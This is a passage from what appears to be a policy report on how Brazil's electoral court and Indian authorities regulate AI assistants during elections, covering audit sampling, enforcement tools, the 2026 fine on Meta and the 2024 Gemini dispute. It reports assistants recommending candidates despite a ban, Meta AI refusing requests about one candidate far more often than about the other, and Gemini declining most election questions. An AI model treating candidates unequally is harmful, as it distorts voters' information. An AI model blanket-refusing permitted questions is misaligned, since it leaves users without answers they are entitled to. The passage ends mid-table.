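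These tests therefore only partly show whether assistants became more compliant over the year. By ITS Rio's measure, they were ranking candidates more often by July. FGV's result suggests that outright recommendations had become rarer by October, after the TSE had met some of the companies and received compliance plans, but two September tests still found assistants suggesting candidates. FGV also did not repeat ITS Rio's method, so the difference between their results could be due to the questions, the coding or a real change in the models.

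### How much a small test can reveal

Suppose an assistant recommends a candidate in 5 per cent of its answers, and a tester asks 25 independent questions. The chance that none of the answers contains a recommendation is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent, and the test would then wrongly suggest that the assistant never recommends anyone. To reduce that risk to below 5 per cent, the tester needs to ask 59 questions.

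If a tester finds no violation in 300 independent answers, the true violation rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, 300 answers in a row would contain no violation 5 per cent of the time, so 1 per cent is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of answers gives approximately this limit. If ten million Brazilians each asked an assistant for voting advice once, a 1 per cent violation rate would mean 100,000 recommendations.

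These calculations assume that the answers are independent, which is rarely true in a real test. An assistant that declines a question once will probably decline it again. Suppose the 300 answers come from 25 questions, each asked 12 times. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same), the standard correction divides 300 by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.5, which is 6.5. The 300 answers are equivalent to only about 46 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. More questions are therefore usually better than more repetitions. Some repetition is still necessary, because a tester who asks each question only once cannot distinguish an assistant that always ranks governors from one that does so half the time.

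Detecting a modest change takes larger samples than most of the Brazilian audits had. A tester needs about 200 independent answers from the assistant before the change and another 200 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the ranking rate from 90 to 80 per cent. ITS Rio's rounds had 11 or 33 answers per assistant. That was enough to reveal Meta AI's reversal, but not the modest improvement one might expect if a company rewrote its assistant's instructions.

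A bigger sample does not help if the questions are unrepresentative. An assistant's answer depends on how the question is phrased and what the user has told it before. Testing with new accounts allows a clean comparison between assistants but leaves out the effects of memory. Invented profiles, like Eko's, capture some of those effects, though real voters are seldom as clear about their politics as the invented ones. Outsiders cannot see private chats, but they can collect Grok's public exchanges with users on X. AFP found users there asking Grok for voting recommendations, including one who asked which candidate best met six criteria of their own. People may ask different questions in public than in private, though.

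### What a regulator would need

One authentic answer that recommends a candidate is enough to establish a violation, because the ban has no minimum rate of violations. Measuring how often an assistant recommends candidates is more useful for deciding whether the company made a serious effort to comply, whether it improved after a warning, and how large a penalty should be.

Either kind of case needs good records. A screenshot is easy to fake, and it can leave out an earlier message in which the user told the assistant to play a party activist. A good log would include the whole conversation, the date and time, the type of account, any saved instructions or memories, and the model version if the service displays it. ITS Rio recorded the assistants' answers in full and dated several examples, which is better than most press tests. Its summaries are less careful. A company's lawyers would certainly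 point out that the May report gives the share of answers that referred to official sources as 30 per cent in one place and 27 per cent in another.

Testers need a fixed set of prompts to measure change, because a new question can shift the average even if the assistant's behaviour stays the same. But ITS Rio publishes its questions online, and a provider could prepare safe answers to those questions alone. A regulator could reduce this risk by using two sets, a public one that stays the same in every round and a secret one with fresh wording. A much better result on the public questions would be a reason for suspicion. Both sets should include follow-up questions, users with stated political views, and lesser-known races such as those for state deputy.

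Each prompt then needs repeated runs on several days, with a new round whenever a provider changes its model. Thirty prompts with ten runs each would give 300 answers per assistant, or 2,100 for the seven that ITS Rio tested. Software can collect the answers quickly, but classifying them takes longer. This is an obstacle for the TSE, because the Folha article that Bahia Notícias republished lists a staff shortage among the reasons supervision is difficult.

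Testers need agreed rules for classifying the answers, and only the TSE can settle the most important one, whether a neutral overview that lists items in some order counts as a ranking. It could publish a few dozen sample answers and state which are legal. Until it does, testers could report two figures, one for each reading of the ban, so that a court could use the one it considers correct.

Two people should also code each answer independently, but their raw rate of agreement can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If each person classified 90 per cent of answers as rankings at random, they would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Actual agreement of 90 per cent would then be only 44 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is poor for evidence in a case about fines.

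Some facts are available only from the provider, such as how many Brazilians asked for voting advice, how often the assistant gave it, when the company changed the model or its instructions, and what its own tests found. The provider's records could also confirm that a disputed conversation took place. Political opinions are sensitive personal data under Brazilian law, so a regulator should normally ask for totals and anonymised samples, and for an individual's chats only with that person's consent or a court order. A court can compel a company to hand over this information, a power that outside researchers generally lack.

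## The enforcement tools and how Brazil used them in 2026

In October 2026 the TSE ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates alike in its assistant, Meta AI. In November it fined the company R$7.5 million for how it had carried out this and 16 other orders. This is the only known penalty on a provider in Brazil's 2026 election that related to an assistant. The court based the fine on a general duty of care, not on the ban on voting recommendations, which has no penalty of its own.

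### Seven tools

Most of the TSE's enforcement tools are in its advertising rules, which it amended in March 2026. The court wrote those rules mainly for published content, so few of the tools fit an AI assistant's private answer to a user.

| Tool | Legal source | Does it reach an assistant's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of unlawful synthetic media | Advertising rules, art. 9º-B, § 4º | Only if someone publishes an image or recording that the assistant made |
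| Joint liability for illegal content | Advertising rules, art. 9º-E | No, unless someone shares the answer and it falls into a listed category, which voting recommendations do not |
| Reversal of the burden of proof | Advertising rules, art. 9º-I | No. It covers cases under arts. 9º-B to 9º-E, and the ban is in art. 28 |
| Compliance plan | Advertising rules, art. 125-B | Yes, but only as a duty to plan |
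| Loss of accreditation to sell political advertising | Advertising rules, arts. 27-A, § 4º, and 125-B, § 2º | Only if the provider sells such advertising |
| Court order with a daily fine | Civil Procedure Code, art. 537 | Yes, once a court has issued an order and the provider has disobeyed it |
| Suspension of service | Elections Law, art. 57-I | Doubtful, because it covers only content that breaks the Elections Law itself |

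Article 9º-B requires the immediate removal of synthetic media that breaks the labeling rules or the blackout around polling day. It also provides for the "unavailability of the communication service", which probably refers to campaign chatbots that pretend to be the candidate. The TSE can therefore shut down a candidate's chatbot more easily than it can correct ChatGPT's answers.

The 2026 resolution expanded the high-risk content in article 9º-E to include political violence against women and copies of anything an electoral court has already ordered removed. It also requires platforms to give candidates and parties a way to report violations, but a candidate cannot report an assistant's answer that only one voter has seen.

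Under article 9º-I, a judge may make the defendant prove that content is lawful when digital manipulation is too hard for the complainant to demonstrate. The defendant must then show how and at what stages it used AI, and that the information is true. This reversal of the burden of proof does not apply to the ban, but it would be more useful against an AI company if it did. In a dispute over an assistant's answer, the complainant may have only a screenshot, while the provider has the record of the conversation. A judge could still apply the Civil Procedure Code, which allows the burden to fall on whichever side has easier access to the evidence, but a complainant cannot be sure that the judge will do so.

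Boselli and colleagues worry about this reversal even in the cases it does cover. A campaign could accuse a rival of faking a genuine video, and the rival might have no record of how it was edited, or might only have reposted it. Automatic detectors make too many mistakes to settle whether the video is genuine. This is a good objection when the defendant is a small campaign or an ordinary user. It is much weaker when the defendant is an AI provider that stores its users' conversations, a kind of defendant that article 9º-I leaves out.

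Suspension is the harshest tool and probably the least suitable. Under article 57-I, a court can suspend only content that breaks the Elections Law, and a voting recommendation breaks it only if it counts as advertising. A court cannot suspend an answer the assistant has not written yet, so it would have to block the whole service, including for people who use it for work or school. The TSE's 2022 power to suspend platforms does not fit either, because it covered repeated disobedience of orders about false claims.

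### A ban without a penalty

Court-ordered daily fines are the most practical way to enforce the ban. But the election lawyer Diogo Rais told AFP in April that the rules do not set the amounts in advance and that companies could challenge them. The 2026 resolution mentions daily fines only for article 15, which regulates campaign loudspeakers. For anything else, a court has to rely on the general rules of civil procedure.

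A daily fine punishes a provider for disobeying a court order, not for the original violation. Suppose an assistant recommends candidates from March until 1 September, when a court gives the provider 24 hours to stop and sets a fine of R$500,000 a day. If the provider fixes the assistant by 2 September, it owes nothing for the previous six months, but if the fix takes until 5 September, it owes R$1.5 million. A provider that doesn't expect a lawsuit therefore has little financial reason to comply unless it is sued.

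Writing a suitable order is also hard when a system's answers vary. If the order forbids every recommendation, one bad answer among millions could cost the provider a full day's fine. A judge could instead set a maximum rate, say one recommendation in a thousand test questions, but that would tolerate something the TSE's rule forbids outright. A judge should probably forbid recommendations in the order and consider the measured rate when setting the fine.

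The only sanction the TSE can apply directly is to withdraw a company's accreditation to sell political advertising, Bahia Notícias reports. In 2026 this mattered to Meta and the short-video app Kwai. Google had stopped selling political advertising in Brazil in 2024, so it had no accreditation for the TSE to withdraw over Gemini. The companies behind ChatGPT, Grok and Claude had no accreditation either.

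Even Meta could arguably keep its accreditation while its assistant ranked candidates. Article 125-B makes accreditation depend on the compliance plan, not on whether the company obeys each rule the plan covers. The TSE could argue that a plan is worthless if the company ignores it, but the text does not clearly allow the court to withdraw accreditation for that reason.

An electoral judge also cannot open a case on the court's own initiative to impose a fine. Under the Elections Law, parties, coalitions, candidates and prosecutors can bring one. A candidate whom an assistant recommends has no reason to complain, and the others may not know about the recommendation. A candidate who does complain draws attention to an unflattering answer. This leaves much of the enforcement to prosecutors.

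### What the compliance plans added

Justice Nunes Marques, by then the TSE's president, set out large providers' duty to file compliance plans in the July order, Portaria 463 (Sacchitiello, 2026, *TSE exige documentação de big techs sobre Eleições*). *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026* (Souza, 2026) reports that the order covers services that share, index, search for or generate content. AI assistants fall under the order because they generate content.

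In March, Boselli and colleagues read article 125-B as requiring a plan only from companies that sold political advertising, because only accreditation depended on filing one. The TSE's president read it more broadly in July, so providers outside the advertising market also had to file a plan. But the resolution still set no penalty for those providers if they didn't.

Each plan must list the company's measures for every relevant rule, with measurable indicators, deadlines and expected results. For the ban on voting recommendations, a company could promise to test its assistant every week with several hundred questions, set a maximum acceptable rate of recommendations, and say what it would do if the assistant exceeded it. These commitments would be much easier to check than a promise to work toward neutrality.

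Mendes (2026) reports in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* that eleven platforms filed plans, which mention labels for AI content and ways to avoid voting recommendations. OpenAI, Google and X were among those that had filed by early September. OpenAI focused its plan on ChatGPT, its main product, which it described as a generative system that follows users' instructions to produce text, images, audio and summaries.

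These plans were useful even without a penalty. A company that has told the TSE how it avoids voting recommendations can hardly argue later that it had no way to do it. Prosecutors can also compare its promises with independent tests. The September audit of more than 18,000 answers found that AI tools were still suggesting candidates after companies had submitted their plans. That is a good reason to ask the companies for their own test results, though it does not prove that any particular company broke its promises.

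Boselli and colleagues criticise the resolution for not clearly requiring the plans to be published. They fear the plans will become a formality if outsiders cannot read them. Their point matters more because the TSE has too few staff to check everything itself. Article 9º-J partly helps by letting electoral courts sign agreements with universities and other bodies with expertise in AI and digital forensics. A university team could run the tests a plan promises, so the court would not have to rely on the company's word.

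### The prosecutors' inquiry

In July four civil-society groups, Conectas Direitos Humanos, ARTIGO 19, Sleeping Giants Brasil and Justa, asked the Electoral Prosecutor's Office to sue before the TSE over ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They supplied as evidence the June report in which the Observatório IA nas Eleições had found assistants ranking candidates.

The prosecutors opened an inquiry instead of suing immediately, according to Bahia Notícias. They wrote to the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Claude and Perplexity and asked for a preliminary response to the civil-society studies. They contacted more companies than the groups had requested but did not contact Meta, although Meta AI had ranked candidates in nearly all its answers in ITS Rio's July test.

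Meanwhile, the TSE was holding meetings with AI companies about the ban. On 27 August the deputy electoral prosecutor-general asked Nunes Marques to share what the court's anti-disinformation unit had learned from them. The request was reasonable, since the unit probably knew more about the companies' efforts than anyone else in government. But it put the TSE in an awkward position, because the court had written the rule, was discussing compliance with the companies, and might supply evidence for a case its own judges would decide. Companies that expect the court to share what they say with prosecutors may tell it less in future meetings.

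None of the six companies is known to have replied publicly. There is also no known lawsuit, order or fine under the ban between September and early December, a period that includes both rounds of voting, on 4 and 25 October. Prosecutors may have received confidential replies, and the inquiry may still be open. Prosecutors could still sue if the ban also applies between elections.

The prosecutors had little time left when they wrote to the TSE, less than six weeks before the first round, although the MPF had been testing assistants with ITS Rio since March. They may also have doubted their evidence. ITS Rio counted a neutral list of candidates as a ranking, and any provider would have disputed that in court. A case about a plain recommendation, such as Grok's advice to a conservative voter to choose Flávio Bolsonaro, would have been easier to win. Some companies were also hard to sue because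 they had no Brazilian office.

### The case against Meta

The case that did produce an order began when the coalition backing Lula's candidacy, Brasil Pronto pra Mais, complained to the TSE that Meta was limiting the reach of pro-Lula content on its social networks and favouring Flávio Bolsonaro. The coalition also submitted tests of Meta AI from 13 October, between the two rounds. In these tests, the assistant refused to create images favourable to Lula but produced campaign material for his opponent, according to *TSE proíbe Meta de restringir conteúdos de Lula e Flávio* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil.

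Meta replied that the fault was isolated and already fixed, and that it had temporarily stopped its systems from generating images of candidates. Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze accepted that the tool's controls had a fault but found too little evidence that it was deliberate or recurrent. On 15 October, two days after the tests, he gave Meta 24 hours to make the assistant apply identical criteria to both candidates, whether it granted or refused a given kind of request. He also ordered the company to explain its criteria and its repairs, and set a fine of R$500,000 for each day it failed to comply.

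By 17 October a majority of the TSE had voted to uphold the order, iG's *Eleições* (2026) reported. Correio do Povo's *TSE forma maioria para ordenar que Meta garanta isonomia a candidatos* reported that four of the seven justices had voted by then. The order's 17 measures, most of them about social networks and advertising, applied until the end of the runoff.

A second demand for information followed on 23 October, two days before the runoff. *X e Meta têm 24h para esclarecer ao TSE suposto favorecimento* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva gave X and Meta 24 hours to explain their use of AI, their criteria for distributing content, their advertisements and their automatic translation. Bahia Notícias' *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta e X explicarem regras sobre IA* reports that the demand came in a separate action that the Lula campaign had brought against Flávio Bolsonaro's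 ticket. X offers Grok on its network, but it is unclear whether the demand covered Grok's answers.

The court voted unanimously on 10 November to fine Meta. The summary of the ruling in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* lists some orders that Meta had carried out, some that it had carried out late and several, including the order on Meta AI, that it had carried out only in part. Meta's own data showed that, before Meta's corrections, the assistant had refused 24.7 per cent of requests about one candidate and 98.1 per cent of those about the other, so it had granted requests about the first roughly 40 times as often.

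A gap that large is hard to explain as an isolated fault. It does not prove unfair treatment on its own, because users may have asked for different things. If most requests about one candidate were for insulting or sexual images, a fair assistant would have refused more requests about that candidate. The refusals would show that Meta disobeyed Bellizze only if they came after his deadline, since earlier ones would just explain why he had to intervene. Still, outside testers could not have obtained these figures, which Meta produced under a court order.

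The R$7.5 million fine covered nine days, three at R$500,000 a day and six at R$1 million. The court set it for Meta's conduct as a whole, not for each failure, so the assistant's share cannot be determined. The court cited delay, incomplete compliance and a lack of transparency. Bellizze complained that Meta had supplied some information in a foreign language, some as aggregate data and some as generic statements, according to Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*.

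The TSE did not find that Meta had tried to help a candidate. It said that would require robust proof of intent, which this fast procedure could not provide. Bellizze also rejected a request to condemn the company for disrespecting the court (Macia, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*). Meta called the accusations of favouritism "false and unfounded" and argued that outside studies of its networks had ignored repeat views of videos and differences between the campaigns' digital strategies.

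Richter writes that the investigation into favouritism will continue, with no date for a final judgment. But the November ruling had already partly upheld the coalition's request, so this investigation may be the separate action before Villas Bôas Cueva.

The legal basis for the case is article 9º-D of the advertising rules, which gives internet companies a duty of care for the integrity of the election. This has an important advantage over the ban, which requires a court to decide whether an answer favours someone. In a single answer, that can be a matter of opinion. Under an order for equal treatment, a court can compare what the assistant does when users ask for the same thing about two candidates. The comparison is fairly simple, although it requires enough similar requests.

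The order also gives some support to the narrow reading of the ban. Bellizze would have let Meta AI create campaign images for both candidates, provided it met the other election rules. If any help for a campaign counted as forbidden favouring, helping both candidates would have been two violations. The support is indirect, because he was applying a different article, but a provider could reasonably cite the order to defend an assistant that writes speeches for every candidate on the same terms.

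An assistant can treat candidates equally and still break the ban. If it recommended Lula to half its users and Flávio Bolsonaro to the other half, every recommendation would be a violation. A case based only on article 9º-D might not cover these violations.

The TSE describes the procedure as summary, with no room for expert examination or complex technical proof, so the complainant must bring evidence that already shows the irregularity. A complete, dated record of an assistant recommending a candidate should be enough. A claim that an assistant subtly favours one party across thousands of answers would be much harder to prove, unless the court first made the provider hand over its data.

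The October order was impressively fast, but the fine came 16 days after the runoff. The court held that the end of voting did not end the case, so a company could not escape a fine by waiting for election day. It is unclear whether R$7.5 million will deter a company as large as Meta. The demand for data and explanations was probably more of a burden than the fine, and Meta met it poorly.

### Why deepfakes are easier cases

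The same case shows how much easier it is to supervise published content than an assistant. One order required Meta to check the labels on 1,204 posts the coalition had identified, and the court found that it had done so. Another required Meta to investigate 255 supposedly inauthentic profiles, which it finished doing late. The court could check each of these posts and profiles, but it had no comparable list for Meta AI because the order on the assistant covered answers it would give in the future.

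Electoral courts were busier with AI in campaigns than with the ban on voting recommendations, which had produced no known judgment by late September. By then, Archegas reported, a research project was already tracking how the courts applied the new AI rules. Candidates watch each other's advertisements closely and have lawyers ready to complain about them. They also have a strong reason to sue, because a rival who uses a forbidden deepfake can lose the candidacy.

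For example, the Liberal Party showed an avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro at its convention. The complaint about it did not require the TSE to investigate how often an AI system produced similar material or what instructions a company had given that system.

The law on deepfakes is still unclear. The advertising rules define a deepfake as synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictional, even with permission. Taken literally, this covers the avatar even if Bolsonaro agreed to it and everyone at the convention knew it was artificial. But Boselli and colleagues point out that some people read the definition as covering only realistic content that seems authentic, which would make an openly artificial avatar lawful. The courts had not settled the question when the TSE revised its rules in March, and the revision did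 not change the definition.

An unclear definition is easier to deal with than unclear facts. Both parties in a dispute over the avatar can refer to the same recording, and a ruling would help decide cases about later videos. When the dispute is about an assistant, the parties may first have to establish what it said, what the user had told it beforehand, and whether it still behaves that way.

Speed also matters more for a fake video, because millions of people can see it before anyone corrects it. Hours before the 2025 Buenos Aires city election, an AI-generated video falsely showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn. Boselli and colleagues presume that the TSE had this case in mind when it banned new synthetic content around polling day. A fast removal order suits such a video. An assistant's recommendations reach people one at a time over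 months, so regular tests and a deadline for fixing problems would do more good there.

### ChatVote and official answers

The TSE also tried to give voters a better source by launching ChatVote, its own assistant for questions about election procedures, in late September, less than two weeks before the first round. Its topics include voting and polling station staff, according to iG's *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações das eleições* (2026).

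If a commercial assistant gives the wrong deadline, the court has to persuade or order a company to fix it. The court can correct ChatVote's errors directly, without a lawsuit or a debate about neutrality. But a mistake by ChatVote would be more serious, because voters have good reason to trust the institution that runs the election.

Read literally, the ban on voting recommendations also covers the TSE, because it now offers an AI system, ChatVote, on the internet. This should cause no difficulty as long as ChatVote keeps to election procedures. With that limit, however, ChatVote does not replace other assistants for voters who want to compare candidates for state deputy.

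ChatVote launched late, so voters had little time to discover it, and no usage figures are known. People who already use ChatGPT or Meta AI every day will probably ask their election questions there. The ban does not require those assistants to link to ChatVote or any other official source.

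## India: the Election Commission and the technology ministry

The Election Commission of India (ECI) has a stronger constitutional basis for making rules than Brazil's TSE, but it has issued no known instruction to providers of AI assistants. Its AI instructions apply to parties, candidates and, more recently, social media platforms. Direct pressure on assistant providers came from the government instead. In early 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) intervened after Google's Gemini gave an unwelcome answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

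### Article 324 and its limits

Article 324 of the Constitution gives the ECI the "superintendence, direction and control" of elections to Parliament and the state legislatures, without listing what it may do. The leading case on the scope of this power is Mohinder Singh Gill v Chief Election Commissioner (1978). During the 1977 general election, a mob in the Punjab constituency of Ferozepur destroyed ballot papers near the end of the count. The ECI cancelled the poll across the whole constituency and ordered a new one, although the election statute provided only for repeat polls at particular polling stations. The Supreme Court held that the ECI could do this because Article 324 empowers it to act in situations the legislature had not foreseen. The ECI must still follow any valid law that covers the matter and act fairly towards the people its decisions affect.

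The Court applied the first of these limits to a new technology in 1984. The ECI had used electronic voting machines at 50 polling stations in the Parur constituency in Kerala. In A.C. Jose v Sivan Pillai, the Court held that the law required ballot papers, and it ordered a new poll at those stations. The machines became lawful only after Parliament amended the statute.

No Indian election statute covers what an AI assistant may tell a voter, so this looks like the kind of gap that Article 324 lets the ECI fill. The ECI is therefore in a better position than the TSE, which has to show that its ban carries out an existing statutory provision. But a provider could argue that Parliament has already dealt with the subject, because the Information Technology Act of 2000 (IT Act) regulates many internet companies. India's Constitution also allows the state to restrict free expression only by law,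 and an ECI instruction may not count as law. The right to free expression belongs to citizens, so a foreign company cannot rely on it, but an Indian voter who wanted an answer from an assistant could.

The ECI's main tool during campaigns, the Model Code of Conduct, has no statutory basis. It grew out of an agreement among parties in Kerala in 1960. It applies from the day the ECI announces an election until the results, and covers matters such as appeals to religion or caste and ministers' use of government resources. The ECI enforces it by censuring politicians, barring them from campaigning for a few days or, in theory, suspending a party's official recognition, which can cause the party to lose its reserved symbol on the ballot. These sanctions work because parties, unlike AI companies, need recognition and want to campaign.

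### The ECI's instructions on AI

The ECI issued directions on deepfakes on 6 May 2024, the day before the third of seven polling days in that year's general election. In a *Joint letter to ECI on deepfakes and manipulated media* (2024), SFLC.in, a digital rights group, had pressed the commission to intervene on generative AI. The directions bound political parties and their representatives. According to the press note *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (Election Commission of India, 2024), parties could not publish or circulate deepfakes and had to remove any within three hours of learning about them. They also had to warn the person responsible and report unlawful content and fake accounts to the platforms. The ECI based the directions on existing technology, criminal and election laws and the Model Code, so they largely restated duties parties already had.

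On 16 January 2025, about three weeks before Delhi's assembly election, the ECI issued another advisory to parties. It urged them to label campaign material that AI had generated or significantly altered as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". Storyboard18's *Election Commission's advisory to political parties* quotes the ECI's reason, the "deepening influence" of such content. Joy's *Delhi Assembly Elections 2025* reports that, days before the advisory, Delhi Police had registered a case against the Aam Aadmi Party, which governed Delhi, over AI-generated videos of Modi and Home Minister Amit Shah.

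The ECI issued a much more detailed advisory on 24 October 2025, shortly before the Bihar election. Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) reports that the ECI this time invoked Article 324 and addressed candidates as well as parties. The label had to cover at least 10 per cent of an image's visible area, appear prominently at the top of the screen in a video, and come within the first 10 per cent of an audio clip's running time. Parties could not use anyone's identity, appearance or voice deceptively without consent, and had to remove misleading content within three hours of being notified, according to Joy's *Contaminating level playing field*. The advisory, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *EC advisory to control misuse of AI content*, describes hyper-realistic fakes of political leaders as "contaminating" fair competition.

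Parties also had to name whoever created the content and keep records of all their AI-generated material for the ECI to check, according to Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*. The records may be the most useful requirement, because a label can disappear when someone reposts a video. But both duties fall on the campaign, not on the company whose AI tool it used.

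For the 2026 elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry, the ECI kept the labelling rules for parties and candidates. In a press note of 19 April, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (Election Commission of India, 2026), it said it had also directed that misleading or unlawful AI content "be acted upon within 3 hours" of coming to a platform's notice. Officials had acted on more than 11,000 posts since 15 March. That total covers all kinds of content, not only AI, and includes police cases and official rebuttals as well as removals. The note does not mention AI assistants.

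Section 126 of the Representation of the People Act may be the closest Indian election law comes to covering an assistant's answers. It forbids the display in a polling area of "election matter", meaning material intended or calculated to influence the result, during the 48 hours before voting ends. The Election Commission of India applies the section to television, radio, print and social media. If an assistant recommended a candidate on someone's phone during those hours, a prosecutor could perhaps argue that the recommendation was election matter, but would have trouble showing who had intended it to influence the result.

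India's rules on political advertising offer less help. In March 2026 the ECI required parties, candidates, and private individuals and organisations to get political advertisements approved before publication, including on social media, according to News On AIR's *EC mandates pre certification of political ads on electronic and digital media* (2026). But official training slides in the Delhi Chief Electoral Officer's *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024) explain that political content on someone's own account does not count as advertising, even when a party or candidate posts it. An assistant's private answer is even less like an advertisement than a candidate's public post, so the TSE's approach of treating recommendations as advertising would be difficult to copy in India.

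Even the ECI's authority over platforms is less certain than its three-hour deadline suggests. In April 2024 a citizen, Ashlesh Biradar, used India's freedom of information law to ask which legal provision allowed the ECI to order the removal of online content. The ECI cited a voluntary code of ethics that an industry association had drawn up in consultation with it in 2019. Under the code, platforms agreed to deal quickly with the ECI's reports. The ECI had sent Facebook 21 takedown orders since January 2023, and said it sent such orders "to social media platforms only". The decision in *Ashlesh Biradar vs Election Commission Of India* (Samariya, 2025) records this reply, which India's Chief Information Commissioner accepted as sufficient.

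The ECI could in principle order the removal of one of Grok's public replies on X, but this would not change Grok's later answers. No such order is known.

The ECI has continued to focus on fake content. Election Commissioner Vivek Joshi warned about AI, deepfakes and synthetic media at a July 2026 conference for about 200 election officials, according to *ECI Actions Based on Constitution and Electoral Laws* (IANS, 2026).

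### The dispute over Gemini

In February 2024 a journalist asked Gemini whether Modi was a fascist. It replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it broke both the rules for internet companies and criminal law, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024). Google said that it had quickly addressed the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

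On 1 March the ministry sent internet companies an advisory saying that their AI systems must not permit bias or discrimination or "threaten the integrity of the electoral process". Anyone offering an untested or unreliable model on the "Indian Internet" needed the government's explicit permission, and companies had 15 days to report what they had done, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. News Arena India reported that Chandrasekhar gave protecting the election as the main reason for the advisory.

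The ministry's wording was much broader than Brazil's ban on voting recommendations. A company can comply with a ban on naming a preferred candidate by preventing its assistant from doing so, but it has no comparable way to know that the assistant is free of bias. The permission requirement was also impractical, because every language model is unreliable to some degree. Chandrasekhar soon said that the requirement was meant for large platforms and not for start-ups, but the advisory did not make that distinction.

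The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. Companies no longer needed permission but had to label untested models as potentially fallible, according to Banerjee's *Ensure AI doesn’t play truant*. The new version kept the wording on bias and the electoral process. The ECI announced the general election on 16 March.

On 12 March, between the two advisories, Google announced that it had begun to restrict the election questions Gemini would answer in India. When users asked about parties or candidates, Gemini typically replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested Google Search. This policy would probably have satisfied even the broad reading of Brazil's ban, but only because it withheld the sourced comparisons that make an assistant useful to voters.

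Google would probably have restricted election questions in India without the ministry's pressure. In December 2023, in a post about the US election, it had already said that it would restrict such questions in its chatbot from early 2024, and it then applied similar limits in other countries. The restriction in India came less than two weeks after the ministry's pressure, which may have affected when it was introduced or how strict it was. Google's quick response to the complaint about the Modi answer is better evidence that pressure works, although that concerned a single answer.

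### The 2026 IT Rules and the takedown system

Section 79 of India's IT Act protects intermediaries, companies that handle information on behalf of others, from liability for what their users post. To keep this protection, known as safe harbour, they must follow the IT Rules, which the technology ministry writes. In February 2026 the ministry amended the rules to cover "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic audio or visual content that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event.

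Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) points out that AI-generated text falls outside this definition. An intermediary whose tools can create synthetic media must take reasonable technical measures against content that falsely depicts people in a way likely to deceive. It must also label lawful synthetic media clearly and, where feasible, embed data that identifies the tool used. These duties therefore cover a realistic fake of a candidate taking a bribe, but not a written recommendation to vote for that candidate. Older duties on unlawful text still apply, but no Indian statute makes it unlawful to recommend a candidate.

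The ministry had first proposed that labels cover 10 per cent of an image, the same figure the ECI gave parties that month, but dropped it from the final rules. The ECI kept the figure for the Tamil Nadu election, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls*, so a party there had to meet a stricter standard than the platform that carried its video.

It is also unclear whether the IT Rules apply to assistants. According to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (ANI, 2026), the government told Parliament in July 2026 that whether a chatbot is an intermediary depends on the service it provides and the functions it performs. An assistant writes its own answers, so its provider is not obviously handling information for someone else, as an intermediary does. If the provider is not an intermediary, it has no safe harbour, and the ministry's main threat, to remove that protection,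 would have no effect. The provider could instead face ordinary legal claims, such as defamation, over what its assistant writes.

The amended rules are powerful for content that people publish. According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a platform must remove unlawful material within three hours of a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer. The previous limit was 36 hours. Election officials can use this system through the states' IT nodal officers, whom governments authorise under the IT Act. These officers dealt with the 11,000 posts in the spring of 2026.

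Many government notices go through Sahyog, a portal that the home ministry launched in October 2024 for central and state authorities, including the police. Its unpublished manual describes no independent review before an official orders a removal, according to The Wire's *Inside Sahyog Manual Modi Government Online Censorship Method*.

A case from Kerala in March 2026 shows the risk. Election officials had sent parties an ECI document that carried the seal of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), Modi's party. They called this a clerical error. The next day Kerala's police, who were under the ECI's control for the election, asked platforms to remove posts about it by public figures and news outlets, saying the posts insulted the ECI and could harm the electoral process. South First's *BJP seal on ECI document* is not a neutral source, since South First was one of the outlets affected, but the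 state's chief electoral officer defended the police's "right to act". The document was real, and a rule meant to protect the election was used to suppress embarrassing news about the people running it.

Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that the technology ministry had issued an advisory calling on platforms to share takedown notices with the users affected. Sharing the notices would help people contest a removal, but the advisory does not cover blocking orders under a separate section of the IT Act.

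The ministry has also tried to give such advisories legal force. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reports that platforms could delay complying with the 2024 advisories or object to them without consequence, because no rule then tied compliance to safe harbour. In March 2026 the ministry published draft amendments that would require intermediaries to follow its clarifications, advisories and directions to keep safe harbour. Human Rights Watch objects in *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) that such documents would replace a court order or formal government notification. According to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), an official said in August that the ministry might bring in this part of the draft separately. The change would make an advisory like the one of March 2024 binding on any assistant that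 counts as an intermediary.

### How India compares with Brazil

The table applies the four tests for a de facto regulator of AI assistants to the TSE and both Indian bodies. It includes the technology ministry, which is not an election authority, because the ministry is the Indian body that tried to do what the TSE did in Brazil.

| Test | TSE | ECI | MeitY |
|---|---|---|---|
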